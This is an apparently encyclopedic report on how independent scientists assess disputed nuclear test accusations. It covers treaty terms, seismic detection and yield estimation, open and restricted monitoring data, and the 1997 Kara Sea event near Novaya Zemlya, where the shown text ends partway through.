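# Independent Scientists as Arbiters of Disputed Nuclear Test Allegations

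## Nuclear test bans and the problem of checking an accusation

A nuclear test ban is an agreement between states to give up some or all nuclear explosions. Weapon designers use these explosions to learn whether a new bomb works, so a ban slows the improvement of existing arsenals and the spread of weapons to new countries. The main agreements are the partial ban of 1963, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996. States could cheat on any of them. A state that wants to cheat will test underground and keep the explosion small. A government that suspects cheating may have evidence that it refuses to publish, so everyone else has to decide whom to believe without seeing that evidence.

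People trying to assess a disputed accusation often turn to scientists. An independent arbiter is a person or body outside the accusing and accused governments whose technical finding others use to judge the accusation. The arbiter has no legal power to decide the matter, and its finding has influence only to the extent that others trust the work behind it.

### What the treaties forbid

The difficulty of checking compliance shaped the treaties from the start. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva and concluded that about 160 to 170 land stations could verify a complete ban. The negotiations that followed stalled over the number of on-site inspections. *White Paper on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Bunn, Drell and colleagues, 2000) recounts that the Americans and British wanted 20 and the Soviet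 Union would accept three. Meanwhile, American studies had shown that a tester could weaken the seismic signal by setting off the explosion in a large cavern, a method called decoupling.

The 1963 treaty avoided the quarrel by leaving out the difficult case, underground tests. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it left the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain free to keep testing underground, and they did. From the early 1960s to the early 1990s, the world averaged about one underground nuclear explosion a week.

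The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, bound only the two superpowers. It limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Nixon's arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow before his defence secretary insisted on 150. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) write that foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, and they think the final figure owed more to the American weapons programme than to verification. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the treaty also allows one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, a provision negotiators nicknamed the "whoops" clause. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, though both governments had said for years that they were observing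 it.

The CTBT goes much further. Article I, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", anywhere and of any size. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, could not agree on the draft, so supporters of the treaty took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September 1996. This was an unusual route for a disarmament treaty, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes.

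Thirty years on, the treaty is still not in force. Article XIV requires ratification by all of 44 named states, each of which had nuclear power or research reactors in the mid-1990s. A July 2026 factsheet from the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring, lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 are not among the ratifiers: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed either. The US Senate rejected ratification by 51 to 48 in October 1999, and the Trump administration has said it will not ask the Senate again, according to the Arms Control Association (2025), a Washington group that campaigns for the treaty. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal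 to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

An accusation still matters before the treaty enters into force. International law bars a state that has signed a treaty from doing anything that would defeat its purpose, unless the state has announced that it will not join. States have also largely kept to the ban. The CTBTO counts tests on ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. North Korea conducted all of the tests this century.

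### The zero-yield standard

The treaty never defines "nuclear explosion", so the term's meaning rests on the negotiating record. The National Academies, the US scientific academies, cite Senate testimony by American officials that the record shows the treaty bans every explosion with a nuclear yield greater than zero. The Arms Control Association traces this zero-yield standard to a proposal President Bill Clinton made in August 1995.

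The zero-yield standard permits subcritical nuclear experiments but forbids supercritical ones. In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives compress plutonium, but each round of fission is smaller than the last and the chain reaction dies away. In a supercritical experiment, the reaction sustains itself and grows. The standard therefore also forbids hydronuclear tests, which barely become supercritical and release very little nuclear energy. All five nuclear powers that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty interpret the ban this way, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The United States had carried out 28 subcritical experiments in Nevada by August 2014, according to the background paper *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

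An explosion of 150 kilotons registers on seismic stations worldwide, so under the threshold treaty the parties could only dispute how large a known test had been. Under the CTBT, which bans all nuclear explosions, they can dispute whether a faint tremor was an explosion at all and, if so, whether it was nuclear. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, the CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd (2026), told the Conference on Disarmament that the monitoring network can detect a nuclear test of about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, two to three percent of the yields at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He added that the ban also covers smaller explosions, "all the way down to zero plus". At the bottom of that range, a forbidden hydronuclear test and a permitted subcritical experiment would look much the same from abroad.

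Experts disagree about whether tests this small are worth the risk of cheating. The physicist Richard Garwin, in his chapter for Bunn and colleagues, held that tests small enough to escape detection would be useless to Russia and China, which already have thermonuclear weapons. A 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences found more uses for them. According to the summary in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), explosions under 100 tons could serve for safety tests and simple low-yield fission devices, and those between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help improve the design of implosion weapons. "Useless" therefore looks too strong for the upper part of the range, although none of these uses would transform a large arsenal.

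### What a seismic record can show

Yield is the energy an explosion releases, which specialists express as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. They use tons for very small explosions and kilotons (thousands of tons, kt) for most weapons. Foreign observers cannot measure yield directly, so they estimate it from the ground motion they record, often thousands of kilometres from the explosion.

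P waves, the fastest seismic waves, squeeze and stretch rock along their direction of travel, much as sound does to air. S waves arrive later and shake the rock from side to side. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so it produces strong P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which tends to produce stronger S waves. There are exceptions to this pattern, and much of the argument over small events concerns them.

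Body-wave magnitude, or mb, measures the size of a seismic event from its P waves. Van der Vink and Paine give the formula as mb = log(Amax/T) + C, where Amax is the largest ground motion in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the wave's period in seconds, and C corrects for the distance to the station. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means ten times the ground motion for waves of the same period. Seismologists average the magnitude over several stations and then estimate the yield from a second formula, mb = A + B log q, where q is the yield in kilotons and A and B are constants derived from past explosions of known yield. Different types of rock need different corrections, and a wrong one can make the estimate several times too high or too low. As a rough guide, Bunn and colleagues equate magnitude 4 with about 0.5 kt for an unmuffled explosion, and magnitude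 2.5 with about 10 tons.

Detecting an event is much easier than identifying it. Detection means finding the signals and recognising that they belong to a single event. Analysts then locate the event and identify it as an explosion, an earthquake or something else. In the five years from January 1995, the prototype data centre for the CTBT listed about 100,000 events, around fifty a day, and only a handful were nuclear tests. Some events are easy to rule out, such as those with a source 50 km down, far deeper than anyone can place a bomb.

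For larger shallow events, analysts can compare P waves with the slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface, which earthquakes generate far more efficiently than explosions do. In a preliminary study, this comparison screened out more than 98% of shallow events as unlike explosions, and it did not wrongly dismiss any nuclear tests. At magnitude 3.5, where analysts had to rely on other wave types, only a little over 60% of events were screened out. Most of the rest could not be classified, and there was no particular reason to suspect them. Below magnitude 4, mine blasts make classification harder because they are also explosions.

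Even seismic data that perfectly identified an explosion would not show whether it was nuclear, because a chemical explosion of the same size shakes the ground in much the same way. Only radioactive particles and gases can confirm with certainty that a blast was nuclear. A well-sealed underground test may leak very little of either, and what does escape can take days to reach a detector on the wind.

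### Who passes judgement

National intelligence services have the most evidence to work with. In the United States, the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC) monitors foreign nuclear explosions with a worldwide system of seismic stations, radioactivity detectors, underwater sensors and satellite instruments. American monitoring began in 1947. AFTAC also receives the CTBTO's data, so it can compare public and secret records. It focuses on places of concern, such as Russia, China and North Korea. Most details of what it can detect are secret, and when the US government accuses another country of testing, outsiders may see only the conclusion.

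The CTBTO has the widest international network. Its International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 337 facilities when complete, and the CTBTO (2026) had certified 307 of them by July 2026. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, 80 radionuclide stations, 60 infrasound stations to detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 11 hydroacoustic stations to detect sound in the oceans. A data centre in Vienna collects the signals, locates events and marks those that look natural or otherwise harmless. Under the treaty's protocol, however, final judgements about the nature of any event "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties" (CTBTO, 2023).

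On the 2020 allegation against China, the CTBTO (2026) kept to that division of labour, giving times and locations and stating that its data alone could not establish a cause. Floyd has sometimes gone further. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports that he disputed claims on social media that two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests, though this was easier than contradicting a member state.

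The treaty provides a stronger check, the on-site inspection. A member could request one based on IMS data, its own intelligence or both, and inspectors would go if at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council agreed within 96 hours. They could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Inspections cannot take place until the treaty enters into force, which is a major reason outsiders are left to assess disputes over small events.

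These outsiders include university seismologists, research foundations, imagery analysts, science academies and government-appointed panels. Hundreds of institutions run seismometers, mostly to study earthquakes, and by 2000 they were freely publishing records of events down to magnitude 3 or below for large parts of the world. The treaty gives outsiders no part in judging an accusation. Its closest provision is for an optional Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts, which would advise on relevant science and technology.

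Independent scientists have been drawn into five disputes over nuclear tests. In September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a flash over the southern oceans that resembled a nuclear explosion. During the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150 kt limit. In August 1997 American officials suspected a Russian test after a small seismic event near the Arctic test site of Novaya Zemlya. In May 1998 India announced yields for its nuclear tests that foreign seismologists doubted. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020.

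### Possible outcomes and four tests of independence

An outside review can refute an accusation, confirm it, or leave it undetermined. To refute it, reviewers must show that the event was something else or that the alleged explosion would have left traces that are absent. A lack of recorded signals rules out only explosions above a certain size. Smaller ones remain possible, which matters a great deal under a limit of zero, though it hardly mattered under a limit of 150 kt. Confirmation is more demanding because it requires evidence that there was an explosion, that it was nuclear and that the accused state was responsible. Seismology alone can rarely show that an explosion was nuclear. An accusation stays undetermined if the records are too poor to decide between explanations, or if competent reviewers with the same records disagree. An undetermined result supports neither government, though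 each has an interest in presenting it as support.

The credibility of these findings depends partly on the reviewers' ties to the disputing governments. Four tests of independence reveal those ties: who owns the data, who pays for the work, who grants access to the evidence, and who appoints the reviewers.

AFTAC fails all four criteria whenever Washington is the accuser, however good its science. The CTBTO is a mixed case because no single state controls it, but it depends on states throughout its work. The states that host its stations own and operate them, and member governments together pay its budget of about $130 million a year. Those governments receive all the data, while researchers receive only some of it. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of the member states will appoint the director-general. The treaty forbids the staff to take instructions from any government.

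A seismologist who works from open records depends less on governments for her data and doesn't need anyone to appoint her, but a government grant may still pay for her salary or instruments. Members of a panel with access to secret evidence see far more than she does, but a government chooses who sits on the panel, what they may read and often what they may publish.

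## Open seismic networks and the data outsiders can use

Before the 1960s, a university seismologist who wanted records of a distant explosion had to request copies from observatories one by one. Observatories used different instruments and many had unreliable clocks, so comparing their records was prone to error. In the early 1960s the United States built the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, with money from the Pentagon's programme for detecting nuclear tests. About 120 stations in some 60 countries eventually had the same set of six seismometers, an accurate clock and a known calibration. Station operators sent the recordings, made on photographic paper, to the United States, where staff copied them onto film and supplied copies cheaply to anyone who asked.

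Academics in different countries could now measure an explosion on the same records and check each other's results. But the network had no stations in the Soviet Union or China, so researchers had to study tests there using records from distant stations.

### From the station to the academic's computer

The Global Seismographic Network (GSN) brought digital recording from the 1980s onwards. USGS's *Global Seismographic Network* lists its founders as the US Geological Survey (USGS), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and IRIS, a university consortium that merged into the EarthScope Consortium in 2023. EarthScope's *National Geophysical Facility Proposal Summary* (2025) counts 152 stations, of which the USGS runs 96 and EarthScope maintains 43 for the NSF. At most sites, a local partner houses and monitors the instruments.

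North Korea's largest nuclear test, at 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017, shows how a seismic signal reaches outsiders. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022) follows the P wave to a GSN station on Wake Island in the Pacific, about 4,300 km away, where it arrived 7 minutes and 25 seconds later. The station's seismometer measures ground motion in three directions, one vertical and two horizontal. The wave is clearest on the vertical channel because it came up steeply from below. A digitiser converts the motion into precisely timed numbers, which the station sends to the USGS earthquake centre in Colorado and to the archive that IRIS built and EarthScope now runs.

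Anyone can repeat this exercise. The 2022 paper includes a 13-line program, written with the free software package ObsPy, that fetches and plots ten minutes of data from Wake Island. IRIS, in the United States, let anyone use its archive, apart from temporary embargoes on some field experiments. A researcher can find out within seconds whether an open station recorded a particular event. The German research centre GFZ also holds data from more than 16,000 stations in over 210 networks, and most of it is open.

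Researchers also use bulletins, which list measurements taken from the seismic records of each event: when the waves reached each station, how strong they were, and the location and magnitude calculated from those readings. The most complete bulletin comes from the International Seismological Centre (ISC), a non-profit body in England that has compiled it since 1964 from readings sent in by agencies all over the world. ISC analysts finish their review about two years after the events, which is too late for a fresh accusation, but the bulletin lets researchers compare a suspicious event with decades of earthquakes and explosions from the same area.

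A bulletin's completeness depends on the data contributed to it. In *Analysis of historical seismograms of Central Asia stations*, Sokolova, Mackey and colleagues found that the International Seismological Centre (ISC) bulletin had entries for 28 of the 48 tests they count at Lop Nor, China's test site. Until 1990, the ISC received no readings of nuclear explosions from stations in Kazakhstan and Central Asia, the closest ones outside China, and relied mainly on stations more than 1,500 km from the site.

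### Who can use the IMS data

The International Monitoring System includes many of the most sensitive stations in the world, but outsiders cannot freely download its data. Each station's data belong to the state that hosts it, and the treaty requires members to protect anything they receive in confidence from the CTBTO. Authorised users from signatory states can access data, software and analysis through a secure web portal, according to CTBTO's *For Researchers and Experts*. Researchers without that status must apply to the virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC).

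CTBTO's *vDec* sets out the current conditions for access. Access is free, but the applicant must usually be an organisation, and it must describe its project and explain what it needs the data for. If the CTBTO judges the project scientifically viable and within its policy, every participant and someone with legal responsibility for the organisation must sign a confidentiality contract. At most three people may request data, and the organisation must declare their nationalities. They receive only the records their study needs, for a set period and area. They may publish their findings, but they may not publish or share the raw data.

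The CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), the policy behind vDEC, contains further restrictions that would matter in a dispute. It excludes products that the Vienna data centre makes for "specific verification cases" and bulletins that include the centre's screening of events. Access ends with the contract. Researchers must also send the CTBTO's secretariat an advance copy of any paper or talk, and the secretariat has five working days to check that the text is confined to scientific results and to raise any objection.

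These rules are better suited to research such as studies of whale calls than to disputes between governments. A seismologist who reanalyses a suspected test with IMS data cannot share the raw records with a critic, who would need his own contract to check her work. vDEC also supplies only archived data, so she cannot use it to follow an event as it happens.

A host state can release its own station's data, though. The IMS has a small group of stations that record underwater sound, and since 2014 Australia, Britain and the United States have opened the data from all of those on their territory. Researchers can sometimes use a nearby open instrument in place of a closed station. Two of the closed coastal stations in this group have open seismometers so close by that the records should be almost identical after a correction for the type of instrument. Other closed stations have no open instrument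 that close.

### What sets the smallest detectable event

A station can detect an event only if the arriving wave stands out from the background noise. Wind, traffic and above all ocean waves keep the ground moving, so a seismometer on an island usually needs a stronger signal than one on hard rock in the middle of a continent. Distance also weakens the wave, and the high frequencies fade first. Small explosions are often easiest to detect at those frequencies, so monitoring them requires stations at regional distance, up to roughly 2,000 km away.

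To be listed by the data centre in Vienna, an event normally needs signals from at least three primary stations, the ones that send data continuously. A single excellent station close to a test site therefore does little to lower the detection threshold if the next two are far away. The finished IMS should have three primary stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 km, of any point on the continents. Software at the centre compares the average amplitude over a short, recent stretch of each record with the average over a longer one, and declares a signal when the ratio passes a set value. It then searches for a place and time of origin that would account for signals at several stations, and analysts review and correct the results. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that about 60% of the events in the final bulletin start from the automatic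 list and that analysts find the rest by other means.

An ordinary station has one seismometer, while an array has many, spread over an area in a regular pattern. The CTBTO (2022) describes arrays as more sensitive than single stations and much better at measuring the direction of the source. Suppose an array has N sensors, and each records the same signal of amplitude s along with noise of typical amplitude n. An analyst shifts the records to allow for the time the wave takes to cross the array, then adds them. The signals line up, so they add up to N × s. The noise differs from sensor to sensor and partly cancels, so it grows only to √N × n. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N.

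An array of 16 sensors can detect a signal up to four times weaker than a single sensor at the same spot. The Norwegian institute NORSAR runs one IMS array with 25 seismometers, for which the limit is five times, and another with 42, for which it is about six and a half. Arrays can fall short of these limits because sensors close together pick up some of the same noise, which then doesn't cancel, and because the signal itself varies between sensors that are far apart. Kitov considers arrays between 1 and 10 km across the most efficient for P waves from regional distances.

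Because magnitude is logarithmic, a fourfold gain lowers the detection threshold by log 4, or 0.6 units. *Lop Nor Revisited* (Waldhauser, Schaff and colleagues, 2004) used the relation mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for explosions at Lop Nor, where Y is the yield in kilotons. By that relation, a drop of 0.6 units corresponds to a yield about six times smaller.

### Why 500 tonnes is not a universal limit

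The CTBTO (2026) gives a single worldwide detection limit of about 500 tonnes for the IMS, but the actual threshold varies with the number of stations nearby, how quiet they are and how well the rock in between carries high frequencies. Several Norwegian arrays are within regional distance of the seas around Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, and seismologists can routinely detect events of about magnitude 2.5 there. Bunn and colleagues roughly equate that magnitude with an explosion of about 10 tons in firm contact with the rock.

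China's test site is harder to monitor. Kitov counted more than 5,000 events in the Vienna bulletins for a wide area around Lop Nor between 2003 and 2025 and sorted them by magnitude. Small earthquakes are more common than large ones, and on a logarithmic plot the counts should rise along a straight line as magnitude falls. Kitov's counts follow that line down to about magnitude 4.0 and then drop below it, which indicates that the bulletins still list many smaller events but miss a growing share of them.

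The yield of a magnitude 4.0 explosion depends on the rock. It is about 500 tonnes by Bunn and colleagues' rule of thumb, which matches the CTBTO's figure, and about 250 tonnes by the Lop Nor relation. Both estimates are uncertain because few yields have been published for explosions this small, and both assume that the tester did not try to muffle the blast. Kitov thinks the IMS threshold is too high to detect a decoupled test of a weapon-sized device.

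Better software could lower the detection threshold without any new stations. A computer can search old records for signals that closely match a known earlier event's at the same place, even when they are too weak for the standard method to detect. In trials on IMS data, analysts using this technique found 50% to 70% more events than the official bulletin contained. Outsiders can use it too if they can get continuous records from the right stations.

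### Instruments near the test sites

Chinese tests at Lop Nor show how much nearby stations matter. For a magnitude 4.5 test in May 1983, Waldhauser and colleagues had readings from only five stations, the nearest 2,336 km away. For a magnitude 4.7 test in September 1988, they had readings from 44 stations, the nearest 236 km away. By 1988 there were many more readings from inside the region, including Chinese ones that appeared only years later, and the small difference in magnitude cannot explain the increase. China's official history also lists a test on 13 September 1979 for which no seismic signal recorded outside China is known.

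The break-up of the Soviet Union gave outsiders access to seismic data from across the Chinese border. Kyrgyzstan has had a digital network of 11 stations since 1991, and Kazakhstan began its own in 1994. IRIS distributed the Kyrgyz records, and the record of a Kazakh station is central to the 2020 accusation against China. Older Soviet records also survived on photographic paper. Sokolova and colleagues recovered seismograms for 19 of the 22 atmospheric tests and 23 of the 26 underground tests they count at Lop Nor, and took about 2,200 readings from the whole collection. The great majority of the readings were new to the ISC, and some came from explosions not previously known to have been recorded seismically.

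The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it said it could not verify a ban. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and three near the American test site in Nevada. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, negotiated the agreement with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy. By July, seismologists from the University of California, San Diego, had their first instruments running at Karkaralinsk, roughly 200 km from the Soviet test site.

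No Soviet tests took place in the first months, so the team studied the background noise and how well earthquake waves travelled through the region. They found the sites very quiet and the rock unusually good at carrying high frequencies, which meant stations inside the Soviet Union could detect much smaller explosions than many people had assumed. In September 1987 the two sides set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons to calibrate the stations.

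However, the Soviet government never gave up control. When it resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during each test, so the stations never confirmed or refuted an allegation. They did show that Moscow would let foreign scientists install equipment close to a secret site, which few in Washington had expected, and they led to permanent GSN stations on Soviet territory. By the four tests of independence, the project did well on money and appointments, since a private group paid for it and chose the scientists, but it failed on access when it mattered most.

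### Where the supply breaks

Host governments can still cut off data. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Within two days, two Russian IMS stations at Dubna and Kirov, which sample the air for radioactive particles, stopped sending data, and others soon followed. Lassina Zerbo, then the CTBTO's executive secretary, reported that the operators blamed communication and network problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary, which is correct while the treaty is not in force. At least two of the stations resumed operating later in August and began to send the missing data.

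The timing looks suspicious but doesn't prove that anyone switched the stations off. Three seismic stations and one infrasound station in the IMS still recorded the blast, and Russia could not have stopped seismometers in Norway from recording it. Data on radioactive particles, which can prove that a blast was nuclear, are harder to replace because the particles thin out and decay on their way to a foreign detector.

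China is a more lasting gap. It has a very large national seismic network, but foreign researchers can freely download records only from about ten stations that it set up with the USGS. Waldhauser and colleagues benefited when China released an annual bulletin with arrival times for 13 of its tests between 1985 and 1996. Arrival times help locate an event, but seismologists need the full records to compare the strength and shape of its P and S waves and so identify it.

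The American archive is still open, with some new restrictions. EarthScope is moving nearly all its data behind a login, though accounts are free, and was due to start limiting hourly and daily downloads on 26 October 2026. Neither change should hinder a researcher who wants data from a few dozen stations for one suspicious hour, but the limits may be more of a nuisance to someone scanning years of continuous data for tiny events. Amazon's cloud business has taken on part of the archive's cost. EarthScope announced in 2026 that the data was joining a programme in which Amazon covers storage and access.

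The stations still depend on government money, which has become less certain. The archive and the NSF's share of the GSN belong to a single research facility, which the Trump administration largely spared in its 2026 budget request. NSF's *Major Facilities Overview* proposed $39.0 million for it, compared with $39.48 million in 2024, while proposing to cut the running costs of the agency's large facilities by 30% overall. The overview lists nuclear test monitoring among the facility's uses. In September 2025 the agency completed a five-year, $200 million award for EarthScope to run it (NSF, 2026).

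USGS stations are more exposed. For 2027 the administration asked Congress to halve the survey's GSN budget, from $7.0 million to $3.5 million. The USGS would then maintain real-time data from about 60% of the stations it runs and pay for no upgrades (USGS, 2026), so nearly 40 stations could stop providing real-time data. It would choose which to keep based on data quality, ease of access, whether other stations are close by, and how much a site helps to reduce earthquake risk in the United States. A remote station near a foreign test site might rank well because it has no close neighbours, but badly on reducing US earthquake risk. Losing much smaller sums can also put stations at risk. The Week's *Alaska faces earth-shaking loss as seismic monitoring stations shutter* describes nine coastal stations, used mainly for tsunami warnings, that were about to shut down after a federal agency cut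 funding worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Congress has so far resisted the larger cuts. It rejected most of those proposed for science in 2026, according to the American Geophysical Union (2026), but the administration then asked to cut the NSF by 55% and the USGS by 37% in 2027. In June a House committee approved a bill that "pushes back sharply" on the USGS cuts (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*). *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (Gerard, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in November rejected the major cuts to NSF research. Neither bill had become law by early December. The agencies were running on a stopgap funding measure, which the House cleared on 1 September and which lasts until 11 December (*House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* explains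 that such a measure holds the USGS at its 2026 level, which for the GSN means $7.0 million a year.

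## Locating and identifying a small event: the Kara Sea dispute of 1997

At 02:11 GMT on Saturday 16 August 1997, seismometers in Scandinavia and Russia recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya. Within four days the US government had complained to Moscow about a probable nuclear test, eleven months after Russia signed the CTBT. Seismologists outside the US government placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the Russian test site, and most of them concluded that it was an earthquake. In November the CIA accepted that it had not been nuclear. This is one of the clearest refutations of a test accusation by outside scientists, and seismologists still use the methods they applied.

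### How the suspicion arose

The CIA was already watching the test site. Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, reported that the head of Russia's atomic energy ministry had recently visited, and that satellite photographs showed test equipment going into the ground, with cables leading from the holes to nearby buildings. An intelligence analyst told him that the activity on 14 and 16 August was "a dead ringer" for earlier nuclear tests. An AFTAC aircraft with radiation detectors flew downwind of the site on 14 August but found no trace of an explosion. Moscow said its scientists had been doing weapons experiments without nuclear fission.

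The seismic data came from the prototype of the CTBTO's data centre, then in Arlington, Virginia. Within about an hour of the event, its computers had calculated a location at sea, more than 60 miles from Novaya Zemlya. AFTAC passed the data to the CIA on 18 August, and the CIA called an emergency meeting of about ten specialists from different agencies. They threw out the readings from Russia and Sweden because they thought the instruments there were not properly calibrated. From the remaining readings, they concluded that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert sent to policymakers that day left out this uncertainty and placed the event at the test site. Through an error nobody could later explain, it also gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian test.

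On 20 August the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, sent Moscow a formal protest about a probable underground nuclear explosion, according to *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998). The next day Frode Ringdal, the director of NORSAR, faxed the Pentagon's nuclear treaty office to say that the event was offshore and at least 100 km from the test site. The Washington Times broke the story on 28 August under the headline "Russia suspected of nuclear testing", and The Washington Post and The New York Times followed a day later. *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997) points out that the official The Washington Times quoted by name ran the office that had received Ringdal's fax.

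### Measuring the distance

An earthquake or explosion sends out P and S waves together, but the P waves travel almost twice as fast, so the gap between the two arrivals grows with distance. People use the same principle when they count the seconds between lightning and thunder. If the event is at distance d, the P wave arrives after d/Vp seconds and the S wave after d/Vs, where Vp and Vs are the speeds of the two waves. The lag between them is therefore

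lag = d × (1/Vs − 1/Vp)

and the distance is

d = lag / (1/Vs − 1/Vp).

Over a path of about 1,000 km, the first P and S waves to arrive travel mostly through the top of the Earth's mantle, at roughly 8.1 and 4.6 km per second respectively. The S wave therefore falls behind the P wave by 1/4.6 − 1/8.1 = 0.094 seconds per kilometre, so each extra second of lag means about 10.6 km of extra distance. Van der Vink and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 8 km per second of lag, which suits shorter paths through the slower rock of the crust.

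The most useful record came from KEV, a station at Kevo in northern Finland that had also recorded the last Soviet test at Novaya Zemlya, on 24 October 1990, from 1,048 km away. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, compared the two records and found that the S wave lagged the P wave by about eight seconds more in 1997 than in 1990. Each extra second of lag corresponds to 10.6 km, so the 1997 event was about 85 km farther from KEV than the 1990 test, and the two were at least that far apart, whatever the direction. Richards and Kim themselves put the 1997 event 1,127 km from KEV, 79 km farther than the 1990 test.

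Comparing two events at one station is more reliable than calculating a distance directly, because nobody knows the wave speeds exactly. At Amderma, the closest station to the event, the S wave arrived 32.65 seconds after the P wave. The formula gives a distance of 348 km, while Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, got 324 km using a detailed model of the region's rock. When two events are near each other, their waves pass through much the same rock to reach a station, so most of the error from uncertain wave speeds cancels out in the comparison.

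A lag at one station gives the distance to an event but not its direction, so the event could be anywhere on a circle around the station. A second station adds a second circle, and the event must be near a point where the two cross. In *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, used the KEV record alone to place the event at least 80 km east of the test site. When they added data from KBS, a station on Spitsbergen, they placed it beneath the Kara Sea, over 100 km southeast of the test site.

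Other groups got similar results. For *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues (1997) worked with a Russian centre on the Kola Peninsula, and each team analysed the event independently. Both placed it at least 100 km from the test site, and the long half-axis of their error ellipse, the area that probably contains the true location, was about 10 km. AFTAC's secret study of 4 September, which a Pentagon spokesperson later described to the Associated Press, put the distance at about 130 km. These distances exceed 85 km because the event was not directly behind the test site as seen from KEV.

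The one-circle problem may explain the CIA's mistake. By coincidence, the test site and the earthquake were almost equally far from FINES, a Finnish station that the United States used to watch Novaya Zemlya. The lag at FINES was therefore nearly the same in 1997 as in 1990, and van der Vink and colleagues think this led analysts to infer that the signals came from the same place. The CIA's estimate left out so many other stations that its error ellipse covered both the test site and the true location. The Arlington centre used three stations for its first estimate and added more over the next ten hours.

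KEV, the research station that supplied the evidence, belonged to the open Global Seismographic Network and not to the treaty's monitoring system. The best treaty station for the area, the ARCESS array in northern Norway, was under repair at the time after a power surge. Sykes adds that many American seismologists could not get even the unclassified treaty data from AFTAC, whereas the KEV records were readily available.

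Showing that an event happened at sea almost settles whether it was a nuclear test. The water at the Kara Sea site is about 400 m deep, and Richards and Kim argued that a nuclear test there was not credible without underwater sound, radioactivity or signs of a huge drilling operation. According to Smith, the CIA searched its open and secret sources for two months and found none of these.

### Telling an earthquake from an explosion

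Location would not have helped if the earthquake had happened under the test site. A magnitude 4 earthquake did happen at the American test site in Nevada on 12 September 1997. In such cases seismologists need a discriminant, a measurable feature that distinguishes explosions from earthquakes.

The most useful discriminant for small events is the ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength at high frequencies. An analyst selects the part of the record containing each wave, measures its ground motion at several frequencies, and divides the P value by the S value. Explosions usually give higher ratios than earthquakes. The analyst then compares the ratio with those from earlier explosions and earthquakes recorded at the same station, because the rock between the event and the station weakens the two waves by different amounts.

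At KEV, the P/S ratio was much lower for the 1997 event than for Soviet nuclear tests. The Los Alamos researchers found that above 4 Hz the ratio was in the range of the region's earthquakes and well separated from that of the explosions. But Ringdal and colleagues, who knew the area's small earthquakes better than almost anyone, judged the P/S evidence inconclusive. Richards and Kim had no KEV record of an earthquake to compare with those of the explosions, so they relied on published work for what one should look like. Their comparison was good evidence that the event differed from a nuclear test, but weaker evidence of what it was.

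Judging the shape of the waves by eye is much less reliable. The Pentagon official in The Washington Times cited "very sharp" signals as a sign of an explosion. Sykes called this poor practice because an earthquake also sends out sharp signals in some directions.

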